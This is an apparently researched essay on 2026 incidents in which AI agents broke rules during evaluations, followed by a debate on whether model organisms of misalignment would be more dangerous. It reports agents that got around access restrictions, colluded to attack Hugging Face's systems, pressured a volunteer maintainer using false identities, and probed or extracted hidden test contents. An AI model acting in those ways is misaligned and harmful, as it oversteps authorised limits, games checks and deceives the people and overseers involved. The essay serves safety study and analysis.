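Several incidents in 2026 involved agents that broke rules while working on tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work alone for very long periods. During an internal evaluation, staff told it to post its results only to a Slack channel. The model instead followed the benchmark's public instructions to submit results to a website. It spent an hour getting around the restrictions on outside access and published its work. After this and other incidents, OpenAI paused internal use of the model. It then trained the model to follow instructions better over long runs, added monitoring of whole runs, and restored limited access. In the several weeks before publishing its account, OpenAI saw no serious circumvention of the new safeguards.

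A much larger incident followed in July. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must use one specified vulnerability to break into a piece of software. About 1,200 of the agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and gained access to some of its internal systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the vast majority were instances of a research model that OpenAI calls "highly-persistent", and about 5% were GPT-5.6 Sol.

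The agents that started the attack on Hugging Face had usually received an impossible task. ExploitGym's creators estimate that the specified vulnerability does not work on 30% to 40% of the targets. The agents had already worked out answers that the scorer would have accepted, but they wrongly believed it would also check how they had obtained them. They attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, about 60 mainly wanted to learn this, and about 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts.

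The agents generally recognised that the attack was outside their task. One noted this and reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Between three and six considered alerting a person, but none did. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read most of the records, and warns that the model's summaries may have been too charitable to the agents.

Later that month the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that agents it was testing had acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise by seven models. Agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used false identities to press a volunteer maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused,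 and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

### Whether persistence caused the incidents

An agent can exceed its authority in its first action, so overstepping alone is not a sign of persistence. AISI does name the agent's persistence as one cause, though, along with a difficult task, open internet access and the lack of an explicit ban on deceiving people. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. Willison, who blogs about software and AI, found the attacks unsurprising given the internet access and the missing filters. Yet only two of the seven models did anything out of scope. Judging by the counts, Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs and Sol in 1 of its 35, while the other five did so in none of their 44. The permissive conditions made the attacks possible but cannot explain the difference between models.

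Persistence could explain the counts, but greater skill or less respect for limits would explain them equally well. Some agents broke the rules after a faulty prompt led them to believe that no permitted solution existed, but AISI found that others did so when they had everything they needed to solve the exercise as intended.

OpenAI reports that the predecessors of the model that published its results gave up on that part of the task when they met the restrictions. Persistence is therefore probably part of the cause, because an agent that stops at an obstacle cannot spend an hour looking for a way past it. But skill may also have changed, since the earlier models had failed to find a way around the restrictions.

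OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well over long runs, and that training the new model to remember them kept it within its limits for longer. An agent that has forgotten an instruction can break it without being unusually persistent. Forgetting could explain why the model posted in the wrong place, but not why it worked around the barrier that stopped it.

In the Hugging Face attack, persistence probably mattered because it kept agents on impossible tasks long enough to find one another. Some ran for days. The persistent model made up a high share of the agents that joined, but this does not show that it was more willing to join than Sol, because the share also depends on how many agents of each model OpenAI launched. Once the attack was under way, more than 90% of agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours took part.

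Other behaviour does not fit well with the idea that the agents relentlessly pursued their own tasks. Some agreed to experiments that would probably make their own runs fail, because the results would help the other agents. An OpenAI researcher noted that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which may explain why they accepted one another's requests so readily. METR did not investigate how training produced the behaviour. A direct test would give the same impossible tasks to the research model and to a version that had not been trained for persistence. However, METR could not query the model, and OpenAI has since deactivated it.

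## Would training a misaligned drive make a model more dangerous?

The models in the incidents of 2026 broke rules while working on tasks that people had given them, and nobody had trained them toward a harmful goal. A model organism of misalignment would have such a goal by design. Researchers disagree about whether the training would also make it complete more harmful work than the model it came from. The argument that it would has five premises:

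1. Current models have skills useful for harm that they leave unused.
2. They leave them unused because they quit, ask, hedge and refuse, not because they lack the skill to go further.
3. Training a model toward a misaligned goal would remove those habits.
4. The gain would carry over to harmful tasks with many steps.
5. Nothing cheaper, such as a prompt or ordinary training on long tasks, already gives the same gain.

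The conclusion depends on all five. For instance, if a prompt worked just as well, the organism might still be dangerous, but nobody would need misaligned training to get the same result.

### Skill that models leave unused

The best evidence of harmful skill comes from AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model is told to break into. The Last Ones has about 20 machines in four sections. The attacker starts with a foothold inside the network and needs 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Another range, Cooling Tower, is built around industrial control equipment. Models can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt on either range.

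In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete solution of The Last Ones. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) gives GPT-5.5's first results on it, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds later figures for both models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the December results for Zero Energy, the harder range that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into, and Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the exact counts.

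| Reported | Range | Model | Attempts solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| April 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | none |
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
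| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

With ten attempts each, chance alone could easily produce a gap like 3 versus 6 successes on The Last Ones. The overall rise since April is too large to be explained by chance alone.

The ranges are easier to attack than a well-defended company. The Last Ones has no defenders, and models aren't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. Zero Energy has automated protection on its machines, but Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that AISI had turned off one of Windows' protections for technical reasons. A mistake in the network setup also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The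 results still leave little doubt that current models have skills an attacker could use.

It is harder to show that the models leave those skills unused. The Astra models solved Zero Energy in every completed run, so they left no skills unused on that task. Partial successes are more informative. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in its first ten attempts at The Last Ones. Three of those attempts were complete, so the other seven must have averaged about 18 steps, a little over half. Since the model sometimes finishes the attack, it evidently has every skill the attack requires.

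However, an agent can have every necessary skill, use them all fully, and still succeed only 30% of the time. Suppose the attack depends on guessing early which machine holds a useful password, and the agent guesses correctly three times in ten. Its latent skill would then also be about 30%.

Results at different budgets are clearer evidence of hidden skill. AISI's narrow cyber tasks each test one skill, and AISI found that models solved about 8% of them only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens. Some of these took up to 50 million. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and it solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. An evaluator who tested it only under the limit would have missed that skill. But the cause was the budget, and the argument about a misaligned drive depends on the cause being the model's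 habits.

### What stopped the failed attempts

For refusals, the evidence is good. The Cybench results described earlier show that they can hide nearly all of a model's harmful skill.

But refusals can't explain the failures on the cyber ranges. AISI tested the models on Zero Energy with cyber safeguards disabled. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that refusals had barely affected its tests of open-weight models either. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally declined a narrow task, mostly in reverse engineering (figuring out how a program works from its compiled form), but the testers got past this by retrying a few times.

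On The Last Ones, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI says the model may have lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or been unable to sustain planning over a long attack, and that it is impossible to tell which from the record of completed steps. Both explanations assume the model was unable to continue, but the record would look the same if it could have continued and chose to stop.

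The progress curves are some evidence against widespread quitting. In AISI's April tests, the average number of completed steps kept rising with tokens spent, up to the limit of 100 million, and AISI expected further gains beyond it. Agents that had quit would not have completed more steps. But a few runs can keep raising the average after the others have ended, so the curves don't show how many attempts stopped early.

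Mythos Preview's improvement between versions is equally ambiguous. The first version AISI tested got stuck on the ordinary computer systems in Cooling Tower and never reached the industrial part. A newer version, saved later in training, solved the whole range in three of ten attempts. Further training may have taught it a missing skill, made it less inclined to give up, or both.

People who believe that quitting hides a lot of skill can point out that pass counts will miss that skill, since a weak agent that quits easily looks incapable. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* provides the most direct support for this view from hacking work. It tested agents in a harness that prevented them from stopping, but the harness changed more than the stopping rule.

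The habits in the second premise should therefore be considered separately. Refusal clearly hides harmful skill in public products. Quitting probably hides some, but the range results neither show this nor rule it out, and a larger budget alone would bring out part of the hidden skill. Confirmation-seeking and hedging do not appear in the published range results.

### What misaligned organisms are like

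The claim that misaligned training would remove these habits is the least supported of the five. The best-documented model organisms show emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of harmful example starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects. In the original experiment, researchers trained models to write insecure code, and some of the models then encouraged users to harm themselves or declared that AI should enslave humans. Experts surveyed before publication had not expected this.

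Those first model organisms were hard to study. The clearest open-weight example, a 32-billion-parameter version of the coding model Qwen-Coder, gave misaligned answers 6% of the time and incoherent ones 33% of the time. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) replaced the insecure training code with three sets of ordinary questions paired with harmful answers, on medicine, extreme sports and personal finance. The resulting 32-billion-parameter Qwen models gave misaligned answers between 18% and 39% of the time and incoherent ones less than 1% of the time.

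The method worked on nine models from three families, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Misalignment and coherence both tended to increase slightly with size. A one-billion-parameter Llama model gave misaligned answers up to 9% of the time and coherent answers 95% of the time. Google's Gemma models were much harder to misalign. Changing a small part of a model can be enough to misalign it. Turner and colleagues trained a single small add-on to one layer of a 14-billion-parameter model, which then gave misaligned answers between 9.5% and 21.5% of the time, depending on the training data, and was still coherent more than 99.5% of the time.

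An organism that talks nonsense can't carry out a long plan. If each step of a 20-step task needs one coherent answer and the chances are independent, a model that is coherent 67% of the time would get through all 20 steps in about one run in 3,000. At 95% coherence it would succeed in 36% of runs, and at 99% in 82%. The later organisms therefore no longer have this obvious barrier, but losing even 1% per step would cancel part of any gain from persistence.

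Turner and colleagues asked each model eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and had GPT-4o rate the answers for coherence and alignment. The organisms didn't have to use tools, recover from an error or decide whether a job was finished, so the ratings do not show whether they quit less often than the original models or lost any skill at long tasks. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) warn that the usual tests can mistake a loss of skill for misalignment. Across eight open-weight models and 13 training sets, they also found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways.

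It is also doubtful that these organisms have a goal. A model that gives harmful answers to 40% of questions and acceptable answers to the rest could hardly pursue an aim over 20 steps, unless it behaved the same way throughout a run, which single questions cannot reveal. The trait may not be stable either. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), when the training responses were matched in length, the models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment, so further training could still push them either way. A few well-behaved examples had seemed to erase *emergent misalignment*, but this was largely an effect of response length.

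One reader of the post by Turner and colleagues questioned whether the models had generalised much. The reader noted that GPT-4o in the original study gave misaligned answers to 20% of the featured questions but only 5.7% of the preregistered ones. The reader also thought that bad medical advice was much closer to bad relationship advice than insecure code was. Turner and colleagues replied that a model trained to recommend the wrong vitamin and then found advising a user to murder her husband had generalised a long way.

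The same reader predicted that this kind of training would not overcome refusals, because the training questions are harmless and the model never practises accepting a harmful request. If that is right, a model trained this way could volunteer terrible advice and still refuse to help with a cyberattack, and refusal is the habit that most clearly hides harmful skill.

### Its own goal or a user's request

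A misaligned goal also differs from obedience to a malicious user. The table shows how each kind of training would probably affect a model's work.

| Task | Model trained to obey any request | Model trained toward its own harmful goal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, set by a user | Works as before | May do less, or sabotage the work, if the task doesn't serve its goal |
| Harmful, set by a user | Complies | Complies if the task serves its goal, and may otherwise refuse |
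| Harmful, serves the model's goal | Does nothing unless asked | May start the task without being asked and keep at it |

The last row is the only one where we would expect a misaligned goal to make a model more persistent than obedience does. In the other two rows, it could make the model less persistent. An organism with the goal of hurting the company it worked for might quit the billing job early and blame the source data. An evaluator testing it on ordinary tasks could then conclude that it was less skilled than the original model.

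Defenders of the third premise can answer that bad advice is a poor model of what they have in mind. A developer could use reinforcement learning to reward an organism for completing long tasks that serve its harmful goal. Such training would plausibly discourage quitting, as ordinary training on long tasks does. But the persistence would then come from the long tasks, and training with a harmless goal might produce just as much.

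An experiment could separate the effect of a harmful goal from the effect of training on long tasks by making four versions of one model. Two would receive a harmful goal and two a harmless one. Within each pair, one version would train on single answers and the other on long tasks. The researchers would measure how many tasks each version completed before and after training, both with and without the option to end the run. If the two versions trained on long tasks improved equally, the harmful goal would have contributed nothing to persistence. The experiment would also need tasks that serve neither goal, to detect any loss of skill or effort. Simulated harms would be enough, since the experiment measures task completion.

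### Whether hard tasks require a goal

Greater persistence in a model organism would matter for safety only if it carried over to long harmful tasks. The main theoretical reason to expect this comes from *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, a 2024 report on AI systems able to do science on the scale of the Manhattan Project. It argues that any system capable of such work will be approximately consequentialist, meaning that its behaviour is best described as choosing actions to bring about an outcome.

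The argument is that such tasks are hard because only a tiny share of the possible sequences of actions leads to success. People can describe success in advance ("remove all the cancer cells and leave the patient otherwise unharmed") but not the steps that lead to it. New and varied obstacles keep appearing that no one can list beforehand, so a system can't have memorised a response to each one and has to work out new strategies as it goes. Successful strategies have only the outcome in common, so a system that reliably finds them must have some way of recognising which actions lead to it.

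The report defines a goal of this type by what determines success. Actions affect the future state of the world, and only that state decides whether the system has achieved its goal. In symbols,

P(success | state, actions) = P(success | state)

Whether a system has met a goal can be judged from the final state alone, but whether it has obeyed a rule such as "never edit the locked ledger" can't, because the billing agent could break the rule and still produce matching totals. According to the report, a system can have constraints like this as well as goals. In the relentless agent described earlier, the constraints have stopped working.

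Zero Energy illustrates the argument on a smaller scale. AISI gave the models only an objective, to recover the scrambled password of the research network's administrator, and planted no route for them to find. According to Help Net Security, the models formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments, combined findings from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen such behaviour in its earlier ranges. The models evidently chose their actions by whether they led to the objective.

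According to the theory, a system able to do hard tasks will be goal-directed. The argument depends on the converse, that making a system more goal-directed will enable it to do harder tasks, and the theory doesn't support that. If goal-directedness is part of the skill, a model that can complete a long attack is already goal-directed without misaligned training, and a model that can't may lack several other abilities too.

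A weaker version survives this objection. A model might have the knowledge for a long attack and lack only the tendency to hold on to an objective when its plans fail. Training could then supply that tendency, and the number of completed attacks would rise sharply. This is most likely to apply to agents that finish long tasks on some attempts and lose their way on others. The 2024 report also says only that capable systems will be *able* to act in this way, not that they will do so all the time, and it warns that it probably contains mistakes, some of which might change its conclusions. It considers work on the scale of years, compared with about 20 hours for The Last Ones.

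Results on short harmful tasks give some support for carry-over, since jailbroken agents that complied in AgentHarm kept nearly all their competence. But real attackers also face defenders, which may make persistence a disadvantage. In the simple model of quitting, an agent that needs ten hours on average to solve a task within its reach completes 9.9% of all tasks if it quits at its usual rate and 33% if it never quits. If defenders notice the agent and shut it out at a rate of 0.5 per hour, these figures fall to 5.5% and 9.9%. Persistence then raises success by a factor of 1.8 instead of 3.3, and the persistent agent gets caught in 89% of its runs, compared with 47% for the agent that quits.

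These numbers are invented, but the direction should hold wherever each hour carries a risk of discovery. Attackers may fare worse than this, since one discovery could lead the defenders to close the weakness for good. Nobody was watching in either range, so the results are weak evidence of how long a persistent agent would survive. Peter Haigh, a senior official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, cautioned that the Zero Energy result does not show that a model could evade a capable security team. He still thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks unaided.

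### Cheaper ways to keep a model working

Even if misaligned training had all the claimed effects, an attacker would have little reason to use it if other methods, such as repeated attempts, worked as well. If each attempt at The Last Ones has a 30% chance of success and the attempts are independent, five attempts have an 83% chance of at least one success and ten have a 97% chance. According to AISI, a run of 100 million tokens costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The cheaper models are also weaker, and in a real network each failure may alert the defenders. But for someone testing an attack in private, repeating it is much simpler than training a misaligned model.

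AISI also notes that anyone who has a model's weights, the trained numbers that make it up, can often easily undo its training to decline harmful requests, and that no developer can withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. It estimates that the best open-weight models perform about as well on cyber tasks as the leading closed models did four to seven months earlier. Haigh expects open models to match Astra's hacking skills during 2027.

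The main problem with the fifth premise is that developers already train ordinary products to persist, because customers want finished work. GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, took a median of 42.6 hours to solve Zero Energy, and its successor took 15.4. Both succeeded in every completed run with an instruction and a harness that let them continue, and neither had a misaligned goal. A misaligned drive can't raise the success rate on tasks that an ordinary product already completes every time.

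Ordinary products can show some of the relentlessness that researchers would be trying to instil. In one task where METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR thinks the prompts in a harness can affect how much a model cheats, so such runs reflect the test conditions as well as the model. OpenAI's "highly-persistent" research model, involved in the Hugging Face attack, is a stronger example of persistence that came from a developer's ordinary aims.

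In AISI's ranges, a person tells the model to attack, and a prompt or a blocked exit works only while someone is using it. A misaligned goal in the model would also affect ordinary use, when nobody had asked for harm and the user believed the agent was doing the accounts. So compared with a persistent product, misaligned training seems likely to change at most which tasks the model takes up. That could still increase its effective dangerous capability, meaning the harmful tasks it would complete in practice, without improving its performance on any task a person gave it.

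The size of this increase depends on the starting model. A model that abandons most long tasks would also abandon long harmful ones if given a harmful goal. The same goal would be much more serious in a model that can already persist for 40 hours. The argument about releasing unused skill therefore applies best to weaker and older models, which often quit, but these also have the least harmful skill to release.

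### The dispute over building misaligned models

Both sides of the debate about model organisms could accept most of this. Supporters such as Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2023 that organisms built from weak models couldn't do significant harm. The emergent-misalignment organisms fit that description because they are small, anyone could already download the models they came from, and their known misbehaviour consists of bad answers to questions. Supporters also expect model organisms to become more necessary as models get better at passing tests, since the best evidence that a training method is safe may then come from trying it first on models known to be misaligned.

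Opponents think that deliberately training misaligned models creates the danger it is meant to prepare for. One critic, commenting online on a proposal to build more model organisms, compared it to testing atomic bombs to prepare for nuclear proliferation. The critic objected in particular to letting misaligned models act in long-running live environments, since the proposal itself had described training on long tasks as the riskiest source of misalignment. The critic would have preferred more theoretical work.

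The comparison with weapons is weak for existing model organisms. A bomb test releases the weapon's full force, but an organism has roughly the skill of its underlying model, and a model with half a billion parameters has very little. The comparison works better as a warning about where the research may go. Training on long tasks would be most likely to make an organism persistent, and researchers need that training to study misalignment in agents that work for hours. Safety research could therefore produce the combination that the five-premise argument describes, even if a misaligned goal alone would not.

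Weak model organisms can also cause harm that does not depend on their skill. Turner and colleagues published their models, code and training data. Readers pointed out that companies scraping the web might accidentally include the harmful examples in the training data of much larger models. One reader thought harm unlikely but saw no reason to take the chance. Turner and colleagues agreed and moved the data into compressed files. The project now protects these files with a password, which it includes in its instructions so that researchers can still use the data.

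AISI's own tests are a useful comparison for strong models. AISI ran Astra, which is far more capable than any of these small organisms, with its safeguards disabled and an instruction to attack. It ran all the Zero Energy tests without an internet connection. In the July exercise, Mythos 5 and Sol had open internet access and acted against real people. An organism that combined Astra's skill with a harmful goal would need at least the isolation of the Zero Energy tests, and could not safely run in the live environments that worried the critic.
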